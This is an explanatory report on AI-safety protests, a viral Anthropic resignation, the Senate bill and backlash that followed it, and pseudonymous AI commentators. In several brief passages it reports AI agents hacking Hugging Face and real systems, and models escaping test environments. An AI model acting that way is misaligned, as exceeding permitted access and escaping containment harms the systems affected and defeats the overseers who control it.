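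Public alarm rose in September 2026, when an AI researcher warned that AI could kill everyone. PauseAI UK gained tens of thousands of sign-ups and demonstrated outside Downing Street. On the same day Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, said the government should "heed the warnings", but she meant warnings from people who develop the technology, not from the protesters.

Two days later, a small demonstration took place outside a technology conference, as Torrez (2026) reported in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. In October a larger coalition held a national walkout to demand a freeze on AI development. Irreplaceable, the group behind the walkout, was created by climate activists, civil rights leaders and national unions, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). Irreplaceable's *National Walkout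 to Freeze AI* page lists a nurses' union, the climate group Sunrise Movement and Stop the AI Race among the partners.

PauseAI marched to Downing Street on 21 November. Two weeks later the environmental protest group Extinction Rebellion followed almost the same route with Pull the Plug, whose *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* page lists misinformation, surveillance and environmental damage but not extinction. Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026) gives figures for both marches. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, a report on the November march by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, gives only a rough figure. Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), a volunteer's account, has by far the highest estimate for February.

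| Date | Place | Reported attendance |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | London | 2 (Miller) |
| 28 February 2026 | London | More than 300 (PauseAI); 500 (Pull the Plug); "thousands" (Extinction Rebellion UK) |
| March 2026 | San Francisco | Nearly 200 (Dada) |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco | About two dozen (Torrez) |
| 20 October 2026 | San Francisco, one of 50 US cities | About two dozen (KQED) |
| 21 November 2026 | London | About 1,000 (Mills); "hundreds" (Anadolu Ajansı) |
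| 5 December 2026 | London | Hundreds (Mills) |

The November figure of 1,000 is at most 5% of the number of people who had signed up to PauseAI UK in September. Turnout in San Francisco fell after March, but the two autumn events took place on working days, and Stop the AI Race was not the main organiser of the October event.

### Does attendance double every seven months?

In spring 2026 Miller wrote that PauseAI UK's protests had been doubling in size about every seven months. The group's appeal to donors described a march of a million people, a figure based on this growth continuing until an AI disaster. At that rate, protests would grow from 300 people in February 2026 to a million in December 2032, 82 months later.

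If attendance doubled every seven months, about 710 people would come to the next large protest, nearly nine months later, so a turnout of 1,000 would beat the forecast. But that result depends on which count for February is right. Attendance would have doubled every five months if it started from 300, and about every nine if it started from Pull the Plug's count of 500. Miller thought that somewhat more than 150 of the February marchers belonged to his side of the coalition, and starting from 150, attendance would have doubled about every three months. At the fastest of these rates, a million people would march in 2029, and at the slowest, in 2034. If the "hundreds" in the Turkish report is the better description of November's turnout, there may have been little growth at all.

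Many curves can fit the attendance figures from a handful of protests. Miller excluded a small protest in February 2025 as an anomaly because he had put less work into it, and he said that attendance always closely followed organising effort. This reasonably explains one bad result, but it weakens the idea that crowds grow by themselves as AI improves. The November march also came after an unusual surge of publicity. Exponential growth must also stop eventually, because a movement runs out of people who are easy to recruit. Miller has since said that nobody should take the specific figure of seven months seriously, and that his chart's main point was that protests were growing faster.

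PauseAI's own reasoning makes the timing worse. If marches doubled in size every seven months from 1,000 people, they would draw fewer than 4,000 by the end of 2027, the year in which "AI 2027" now forecasts that AI will replace the best human researchers. Even a million marchers might not be enough to win a pause. At least 750,000 people, by the police estimate, marched in London against the Iraq war in February 2003, and Britain joined the invasion a month later. Without the disaster in Miller's scenario, the growth rate gives little reason to expect a pause.

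Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, plan to begin with a large crowd. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on their book's website, invites people to march in Washington for a treaty banning superintelligence. Their institute, MIRI, says the march will go ahead only if 100,000 people pledge to attend, so nobody has to worry about travelling to a tiny protest. According to *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March*, the organisers aim to give at least a month's notice once the target is met. A supporter who checked during 2026 found little more than 1,000 pledges, about 1% of the target.

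### Which dangers move people to act

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest, published evidence that warning of human extinction is a poor way to recruit people. In a preregistered trial, meaning one planned in full before data collection, it randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured how willing they were to act. On the lab's index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

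The index ranks the harms, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers would act. The ranking still matches events. In the same period as the London march, a petition with just over 1,800 signatures helped stop a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. Residents can picture a data centre's noise and its effect on their electricity bills, and they know which local officials to contact. Voters have no example of a superintelligence to look at, and the people who could stop one are far away.

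PauseAI, though, needs only the small share of people whom the extinction argument moves strongly enough to give up their weekends, and a trial that compares averages may miss them. The messenger may also matter. Tens of thousands of people joined PauseAI UK after a warning from inside the industry, which probably frightened them more than a survey text would have. ControlAI has used the risk of extinction to win over legislators, who can act on a distant danger more directly than voters can.

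PauseAI has adapted its message for the general public with its jobs campaign, "AI is not just coming for your job". In France, activists collected more than 70 testimonies, held demonstrations in three cities and sent an estimated 1,000 or more emails to decision-makers. In experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe without making them care less about immediate harms. PauseAI has more reason to worry about the reverse, because someone who joins to protect a job or a water supply may have no interest in a treaty on superintelligence.

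### Arrests, hunger strikes and violence

Stop AI, which chose civil disobedience, demands in its campaign document that OpenAI be shut down and permanently banned. It justifies this partly with a 2023 poll in which 63% of Americans wanted regulators to actively prevent superintelligence. Respondents who held this view did not necessarily approve of blocking an office. Members of Stop AI blocked the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco building in 2024 and 2025, and police arrested several of them. In November 2025, an investigator for the public defender's office, which represented the defendants, walked on stage during a talk by Sam Altman to serve him a subpoena. This drew more press attention than the blockades had.

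In September 2025, Stop AI's co-founder Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Trazzi and another activist, Denys Sheremet, held shorter strikes outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi wanted Hassabis to say that the company would stop releasing frontier models if its rivals did too, and he later made a similar demand in his marches. Hassabis made his remark about supporting a pause within a few months. No evidence connects it to the hunger strike, and it was not tested because DeepMind's rivals had not agreed to pause.

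The worst dispute concerned Stop AI's other founder, Sam Kirchner. In November 2025 the group said he had attacked a member who refused to give him access to its money, and had renounced non-violence. His colleagues feared he might get a weapon and harm people at AI companies. They expelled him and told the police. On 21 November, after his colleagues found his Oakland home unlocked and empty, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices, Wired reported. Stop AI said it remained committed to non-violence.

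In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the incendiary language of "doomers". A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Lehane has an interest in discrediting OpenAI's critics, and the book advocates a treaty, not attacks on individuals. But a writer who tells a large audience that a few companies are about to kill everyone cannot control how every reader responds.

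PauseAI treats any association with violence as a threat to its survival. Its rules require it to disown anyone who advocates violence, and PauseAI US tells its volunteers to follow the law scrupulously. Da Rui and Fournes think the organisation could reverse the damage from such an association if it acted quickly, but that the damage would otherwise be catastrophic.

Lawful groups can sometimes gain from more disruptive ones, because their own demands look moderate by comparison. Social Change Lab and its collaborators found that after the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked a London motorway in 2022, people who were more aware of the group became more supportive of the milder Friends of the Earth. Because this evidence concerns peaceful disruption, it gives activists who want to pause AI development some reason to tolerate blockades, but no reason to excuse threats against AI companies'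 staff.

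## The resignation thread that reached Congress in September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. His warning brought PauseAI UK tens of thousands of sign-ups. Within two days Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and reporters were describing a bipartisan safety bill. "AI 2027" had taken almost seven weeks to come up in an interview with the vice president, and the proposal for company safety plans took two years to become law in California. Coxon's warning reached Congress much faster, but the senators were probably working on AI already, and they had not introduced a bill by the end of September.

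### Seven posts and the replies

Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. He joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on GPT-4o and moved to Anthropic in 2026, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. He had not spoken publicly about his fears before the announcement, which the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge describes as his first tweet.

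In the first post, on the evening of 8 September in California, Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) reproduces some of the other posts. Coxon expected systems that could "hack anything" and wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives tone this down for the press.

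*I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), quotes the later posts. Coxon wrote that Anthropic understood the stakes but was locked in a race because it trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He thought a private company should not launch the last stage of AI development from its own Slack, and suggested that the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

He revealed no misconduct. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared pressure to race would make it cut corners later (Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026)). No single breakthrough made him leave. He told Time that things were speeding up and were "not under control", in an interview that appears in The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*.

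Coxon's former colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and co-wrote the 2019 paper on deceptive alignment, replied within hours. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance of that happening within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution". Anthropic's official statement praised the company's safeguards. Hubinger's estimate is personal and nobody can check it, but his reply confirmed Coxon's claim about what people at the company believe.

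The first post had more than 90 million views in under 24 hours, 169 million by 13 September and 173 million by the 25th. X counts a view each time the post appears to a logged-in user, so far fewer people saw it. Still, it had clearly reached people outside the usual audience for AI safety. Coxon had a Wikipedia article by Wednesday, and Gizmodo noted that he had frightened the singer Sheryl Crow.

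On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He too worried about AI that improves itself, "including at Anthropic", and about a swarm of OpenAI's agents that had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But he differed on the remedy, writing that pacing did not mean halting model training. Anthropic would set its own pace and invite outside evaluators to watch.

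Sam Altman and Elon Musk also endorsed finding ways to pace development, and on Monday 14 September AI-related shares fell around the world. The idea predated Coxon's thread, though he may have hurried the chief executives into endorsing it. In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and Pachocki, had asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI.

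The polling firm Blue Rose Research found that AI's salience, meaning how prominent the subject is in people's minds, rose more in one week than in the past year, according to Tyler Johnston's study of the backlash against Coxon, described below. The finding fits the volume of news coverage, but salience doesn't measure what people want done about a subject, and AI still decided few votes two months later.

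### The draft in the Senate

Politicians reacted within about 48 hours, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Besides Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, though according to paddo he had begun drafting it before Coxon resigned. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning development of "out-of-control" models.

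The bipartisan bill probably predates the thread as well. Early on 10 September, less than two days after Coxon posted, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce it as early as the following week. Senators rarely get a bill on a new subject that far in two days.

Unnamed Senate aides and a lobbyist described the draft to Reuters. Rozen (2026) reported on 11 September, in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, that it would create a "duty of care" requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". The government could ask federal courts to block a model's release. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), which carries a later Reuters story, adds that the commerce secretary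 could ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The reported terms included a duty to take reasonable precautions and a power to stop dangerous releases, which made them closer to California's vetoed SB 1047 than to the milder SB 53. It was surprising that Cruz negotiated them, although overriding state laws would have given him part of what he lost in the 2025 moratorium vote. The terms did not include Coxon's suggestion of a temporary ban on improving models.

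On 12 September a Pakistani newspaper reported that Cruz, the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, were co-sponsoring one bill (The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026)). That was premature, because a bill has no sponsors until a senator introduces it. On 29 September *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) cited Cruz and Klobuchar, who were leading the negotiations, as saying that the talks were at a standstill and the committee would not act before the November election. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," said Cruz, who was frustrated that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress.

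Preemption was one likely obstacle. On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Thune and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, calling for a strong response to the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts". They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The last demand contradicted the draft. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, Encode AI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, as well as Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, so the thread's effects reached well beyond the movements.

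Other politicians then went ahead with their own plans. President Trump issued his "super intelligence" order on the day the stalemate became public. In early October the top Democrat on Cruz's committee published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, and on the same day a House Democrat proposed a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

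The Cruz and Klobuchar draft had not become law by the end of November. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will expire in early January if it isn't enacted, and Cruz will then lose the committee chair. Democrats will still need Republican votes to pass a new version, and getting them will probably require another deal on state laws.

### Who was ready in advance

Suspicion of Coxon appeared on conservative websites on 10 September. Stauffer (2026), in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, linked Coxon's warning to the push for new rules and wrote that Coxon had spent only six weeks at Anthropic. Bolt (2026), in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, wrote on Townhall that the story had become "a lot more complicated".

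Coxon told Axios he had been at Anthropic for four months and needed two more for his shares to vest. The Daily Caller reported that he joined in July, which contradicts this. By either account, he had spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI. He still owns OpenAI shares, so a pause in AI development would probably cost him money.

The more serious claim came from Pirate Wires, a technology publication, which reported on 24 September that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent people in AI safety, had been booking Coxon's interviews. One source with direct knowledge told Pirate Wires that the firm had also booked interviews for Nate Soares, MIRI's president, ahead of time, to overlap with Coxon's announcement. SmokingJoe (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, copied the publication's summary to the forum Free Republic.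 RedState, which has the same owner as Townhall, ran the story the next day as *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith, 2026), but its version adds no independent confirmation.

Coxon gave The Wall Street Journal an exclusive, and its story appeared 18 minutes before the thread. Three accounts that write about AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Nathan Lambert, who supports open models and thinks extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, wrote in his newsletter, Interconnects, that he suspects Coxon told advocacy groups in private chats that morning and asked for help spreading the posts. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of "AI 2027", appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert called this "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign, since nobody involved knew how far the thread would spread.

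The evidence about DEY. is thinner. It comes from unnamed sources, and the claim about Soares comes from only one. Before the report, Coxon said he was not working with any third-party organisation. That may have been true at the time if DEY. began to help only after many requests came in. If the firm booked Soares around the date of the resignation, somebody had told it the date in advance, but that would not show that anyone else wrote the posts or suggested the resignation. Booking interviews is also less secretive than covertly paying influencers, because the journalists know whom they are dealing with.

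Pirate Wires' summary does not name anyone who paid for DEY.'s work. Critics also tried to trace money through fellowships in AI safety advocacy. Nobody had answered that claim, but paddo considered it weaker than the evidence of a press embargo.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long wanted to build AGI, made a different accusation on 15 September. His *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) argues that Coxon belonged to an effective altruist network before he joined either company, and that he chose when to go public with the network's help. Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear seems sincere. If he is right about the history, it would be a mistake to treat Coxon as a neutral engineer frightened by the work itself. But Hubinger, Marks and Benton did not rely on Coxon's word for what they and their colleagues believed.

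Established advocacy groups could take up the story without a secret plan because they already had staff, mailing lists and demands ready for such events. Public Citizen, a consumer group, issued a statement titled *Concerns over AI Corporations’ Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch* and then signed the letter to the Senate.

### The counter-campaign

The backlash was just as quick. The most detailed account is by Johnston (2026), who writes for Model Republic, a publication of the Midas Project. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, he used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts that attacked AI safety advocates. He sorted the tweets into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising the evaluator METR, and arguing that existing liability law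 makes regulation unnecessary. All nine had circulated before, but they became much more common straight after Coxon's thread and Amodei's essay.

Johnston concludes that much of the activity came from accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups. He names Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future, the All-In podcast, Innovation Council Action, and Alliance for the Future, which is close to e/acc. But he also found heavy posting by commentators with no known industry ties, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, and by a few people on the left who dismiss fears of AI as industry hype.

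The Midas Project is an advocacy group that campaigns on AI, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Johnston searched for attacks on AI safety and then studied the accounts that made them, so he cannot tell what share of all criticism came from people linked to the industry. A rise in hostile posts after the biggest AI story of the year does not prove coordination, because people respond to news. He did not run the same search on the other side, where posts about Coxon must have risen at least as steeply. His evidence of the accounts' affiliations is more useful, since readers can check who employs or funds them.

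Critics of Coxon made the same mistake when they treated three quick reposts as proof of a plot. Johnston partly concedes the parallel. He acknowledges that well-funded groups are trying to publicise the risks of AI, and argues that the accusation of a paid campaign applies to the accusers as well as their targets.

The administration joined in. Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX", and the White House reposted the Pentagon account's line, "Americanism, not effective altruism". On 25 September, Johnston thought the effort was working in many ways. The Senate talks stalled four days later. The effort is one plausible reason, but so are the election calendar and the dispute over state laws, and Cruz, a Republican close to the industry's position, still wanted a bill. Lambert had expected accelerationists to dismiss every safety measure as mass delusion, and worried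 that this would leave little room for people who take AI's risks seriously but do not expect extinction.

### Why this resignation travelled

Lichtenberg counts at least four earlier departures or joint statements over safety since 2023. The table shows the ones that allow the best comparison.

| Warning | Who gave it | Reach | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, on leaving Google | Interview with The New York Times | ChatGPT was new, and data centres were not yet a political issue |
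| May 2024 | Jan Leike, on leaving OpenAI | 6.1 million views | Opposition to data centres barely registered |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, on leaving Anthropic's safeguards team | About 1 million views | Opinion was just turning against data centres |
| July 2026 | More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies | Open letter | Two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped a test environment |
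| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, on leaving Anthropic | 173 million views | Models had escaped tests at several companies, and most people opposed a local data centre |

Coxon got 28 times as many views as Leike, although his argument was not new and he had less standing than Leike or Hinton. Using his real name may have been necessary, because it let reporters confirm his employment and colleagues vouch for him. But it cannot explain the difference, since all three were insiders who used their real names. The exclusive helped the story start, but people who resign with a message often arrange one.

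paddo attributes the difference to Hubinger's reply, since earlier resignations met with silence from inside the companies. The reply came early enough to have helped the thread spread, but a fast-spreading post also gives colleagues more reason to comment, so the causation may run both ways. Pachocki and several Anthropic co-founders had also agreed publicly in July, and their letter caused far less alarm.

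Coxon told Wired that it was "basically a question of timing" and pointed to the recent incidents. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) also reports that he cited the danger of models becoming too powerful to control. Timing is the best-supported explanation, because between Sharma's resignation and Coxon's, AI agents had broken into real systems and most Americans had come to oppose data centres near their homes. By September, 77% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey worried about higher electricity rates. Lichtenberg believes this anger gave Coxon an audience ready to distrust the companies. But people can oppose a data centre without fearing extinction, and nobody has shown that opponents of data centres spread the thread.

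Chance could explain much of the rest. Lichtenberg cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who described an "availability cascade", in which people repeat a claim because hearing it often makes it seem more plausible. A small accident, such as which accounts share a post first, can start a cascade for one post while an almost identical one goes unnoticed. True warnings spread this way as easily as false ones, so the number of views isn't evidence of whether Coxon is right. We also can't tell good timing from luck based on one success among several failures. A similar resignation in the same climate would be a better test.

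## Influential writers who use pseudonyms

Several writers who shaped the argument over AI used pseudonyms, which made it much harder for readers to check who they were and what they knew. Jacob Coxon, who wrote later, signed his warning with his real name.

### What accountability requires

Writers who help change the law affect even people who have never read their work. Those people have a fair claim to know what a writer stands to gain. They also need a record of the writer's past statements to check whether those were right and consistent. Somebody must be able to hold the writer accountable for lying or doing harm, and it should be clear whether the writer speaks alone or for an employer, client or group.

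When a writer keeps one pseudonym for years, anyone can check their record by reading back through the account's posts. The writer also faces some penalty for losing readers' trust, since the name took years to build. But they can drop it and start again, and employers or professional bodies may never connect the disgrace with a person.

A pseudonymous writer's interests are harder to check. The writer can volunteer that they run an AI company, but nobody can verify the statement or notice what it leaves out. Readers also can't be sure whom the writer speaks for, or whether several people share the account. An American court can still order a platform to hand over a user's details in a defamation case, but the person suing must first persuade a judge and may get only a disposable email address.

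### Beff Jezos

On 1 December 2023 the Forbes reporter Emily Baker-White named Guillaume Verdon as the man behind Beff Jezos, the best-known founder of e/acc. Forbes had matched details that Jezos let slip about himself with public facts about Verdon. It also asked Catalin Grigoras, who directs a media forensics centre at the University of Colorado Denver, to compare recordings of Jezos with talks Verdon had given under his own name. Grigoras found that the speaker was almost three million times more likely to be Verdon than anyone else. Such a figure depends on the voices the analyst uses for comparison, so the biographical matches mattered too. Verdon confirmed in an interview that he was Jezos.

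Forbes justified naming Verdon by saying that his influence was growing and that the public had an interest in knowing who he was. The best support for this was that he had founded Extropic, an AI hardware company that would profit if people built AI faster, as he was urging them to do. Dodds describes a San Francisco club night that Extropic co-sponsored. Most guests could not have known that the company's founder also led the movement they were celebrating.

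Pirate Wires (2023) published an angry reply by its editor, Mike Solana, the day after the Forbes article. Solana argued that Verdon had very little power, with an early-stage start-up and about 50,000 followers. He also objected that Forbes had revealed Verdon's name against his wishes and interviewed him under "extreme emotional duress". He thought the real targets were Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of Y Combinator, whom the article treated as Verdon's followers.

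Solana was right that Verdon held no office and had drafted no law, but follower counts are a poor measure of influence when the followers include people like Andreessen, who had honoured the account in his manifesto six weeks earlier. The commerce secretary attacked e/acc by name the same month. A harder objection is that Forbes could have reported the business interest without naming him, but a description such as "a former Google quantum engineer who founded a secretive AI hardware company" would have identified Verdon within hours.

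Being identified seems to have done Verdon limited harm. According to The New Atlantis, he posted a photograph of himself under his real name the next day. A week later he discussed the episode on Upstream's *Beff Jezos on doxxing, e/acc, and why crypto will save AI* (2023), and Extropic raised money from investors that month. He may have received private threats that outsiders don't know about, and he did not choose to take the risk. But he spoke more in public afterwards, and readers could now give his views less weight because of his financial interest.

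### Scott Alexander

Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist whose blog, Slate Star Codex, was among the most widely read by rationalists. He explains in *Statement on New York Times Article* that he began blogging in college under his real first and middle names, leaving out his surname to stay anonymous. Early in 2020 he learned that The New York Times planned an article about the blog and would print his surname. That June he deleted all 1,557 posts.

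Alexander feared that publishing his real name would put him and his patients at risk. According to Aaronson's *Pseudonymity as a trivial concession to genius*, the Times would not make an exception, even though its article was going to be favourable. The Desk (2020) quoted Philip Corbett, who oversaw the paper's standards, as writing that editors try to balance fairness and privacy with their chief goal, "to tell readers what we know". The Desk also noted that Alexander admitted some readers had already worked out his surname.

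About 8,000 people signed a petition asking the Times to leave out Alexander's full name. He resigned from his clinic, started a low-cost practice, moved his writing to Substack and disclosed his full name in January 2021, according to Aaronson's *A grand anticlimax*. The Times published its article the following month. Deleting the blog had spread the name much further than an article might have, because trolls posted it wherever they could and other magazines covered the story. Alexander estimates in *Still Alive*, on Astral Codex Ten, that he lost a five-digit sum in income from advertising and supporters.

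The case for naming Alexander was weaker than for naming Verdon. He says he has never worked in the technology industry, so publishing his surname would not have revealed a hidden company. It would have let his patients find his opinions and exposed him to complaints to his employer. The Times could still argue that a writer whose ideas circulate among the people building AI is a proper subject for a profile, and that profiles name their subjects. Some of Alexander's admirers warned the others not to assume malice, since people can reasonably disagree about when publishing a real name is worth the harm.

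Alexander also had one of the longest records of any writer in these movements. He had posted on LessWrong as Yvain before he started Slate Star Codex, and regular readers knew that both were him. But the deletion showed that a writer can erase such a record. Alexander restored the posts, and readers had saved copies, but a less popular writer's mistakes could disappear for good. He became directly involved in AI policy later, through "AI 2027" and Lightcone Commons, when his real name was widely known.

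### Roon

Roon is the pseudonym of a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts about the company, its rivals and the future of AI. In *Read the Roon*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) disagreed with him about whether AI development should simply go ahead, but called him one of the few candidates for a "Worthy Opponent" because he engages with the actual questions. Mowshowitz judged Roon's arguments, as defenders of pseudonyms hope critics will.

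Roon was less convincing in 2026, when commenting on OpenAI's politics. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were among the main donors to the super PAC network Leading the Future. Roon wrote that it was a mistake to equate the network with OpenAI's Global Affairs group, which lobbies for the company, because "they have entirely opposite views on certain issues". Obsolete, a newsletter on the politics of AI, collected the replies. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, answered that congressional offices routinely describe Leading the Future's positions as what "OpenAI wants". Michael Page, a former OpenAI lawyer, believed that the network would not exist in its current form without Chris Lehane, who runs Global Affairs.

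OpenAI's official position supports Roon. Its *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) states that the company does not direct the network, that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity and that employees who take part in politics speak for themselves. But Lehane has acknowledged that he was consulted when the network was starting. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that the head of the network's nonprofit arm also told reporters in May that OpenAI was one of his funders, which both organisations deny. Both statements could be true, Roon's about policy positions and Kasten's about how Congress hears them.

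Readers had no good way to tell how Roon knew what he wrote about Global Affairs. An engineer might have seen no more of its work than the public did, while someone close to the executives might have seen a great deal. Kasten and Page wrote under their own names, so a reporter could look up their careers and judge what they were likely to have seen. Roon does disclose his employer, which Jezos did not, but a reader could take the same post for the company's position or for an insider's independent view.

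Several of his colleagues joined the argument under their own names. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, welcomed the June statement and wrote that he disliked much of what he had heard about Leading the Future. Another researcher, Shantanu Jain, was pleased to have something to show congressional staff. Leo Gao had gone further in March, publicly accusing OpenAI of "window dressing" in its Pentagon contract, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*. These cases weaken the claim that employees can speak only under a pseudonym, though AI researchers are scarce and so can take more risks than most workers.

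Donations leave less doubt about who is trying to influence policy. Election filings show that Greg and Anna Brockman gave the network $12.5 million each, Gizmodo reported. Fearn (2026) reports in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, which opposes the network. Donors who give more than $200 must let the committee report their name, occupation and employer. Roon may have influenced as many readers as those seven donors influenced voters, but he did not have to disclose any of this information.

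| Writer, while using the pseudonym | Interests that readers could see | Record | Who could impose a cost | Whom the writer spoke for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beff Jezos, until December 2023 | None of importance; his AI hardware company stayed hidden | Posts and essays since 2022 | Followers only | A movement, with its link to his company undisclosed |
| Scott Alexander, until January 2021 | His profession but not his employer | More than a decade of posts, which he removed for some months | Readers, and his clinic if it learned of the blog | Himself |
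| Roon | His employer and type of work but not his shareholding | Years of posts | Readers, and OpenAI, which presumably knows who he is | Himself, though some readers hear the company |

### The case for pseudonyms

Fear of employers is the strongest reason to use a pseudonym in AI policy, and that fear has a factual basis. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of "AI 2027", refused. OpenAI dropped the practice after Vox exposed it. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. Six of them withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

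Pseudonyms also protect people who criticize their own movement. In January 2023 about ten effective altruists published a long critique of their movement on the EA Forum under the name ConcernedEAs. They argued that a few donors had too much power over what members felt able to say, and they stayed anonymous because those donors and their grantees controlled the movement's jobs. When one funder dominates a movement, requiring critics to sign their names would silence many of the people who know it best.

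Another defence of pseudonyms is that they keep readers from judging a claim by the writer's status, as readers often do, instead of by the quality of the argument. "AI 2027" could correct its forecasting model in response to the critic titotal, whose identity didn't matter because anyone could check the mathematics. This defence works for evidence that readers can inspect, but it fails when the writer asks for trust, as Roon did when he described a relationship inside his company.

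Defenders also point to the *Federalist Papers*, the 85 essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published as "Publius" in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the US Constitution. Their opponents signed themselves "Brutus" and "Cato". The Supreme Court cited this tradition in 1995 when it struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. But Hamilton and Madison had sat in the convention that drafted the Constitution, so they were praising a document without telling readers that they had helped to write it. That is close to what critics held against Verdon. American law also protects anonymous argument much more than anonymous political spending, and in 2010 the same court upheld disclosure rules for election spending.

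### The case against, and officials who pass posts on

It is hard to tell people who use pseudonyms for protection from people who use them to deceive. A frightened employee, an investor promoting a business and a paid operator running a fake account can all produce the same post. Readers who can't tell them apart must either trust all three or distrust all three, and the employee loses either way. The risk of retaliation is a persuasive reason to use a pseudonym when the writer is weaker than the institutions they criticise, but it becomes less persuasive as the writer gains influential readers.

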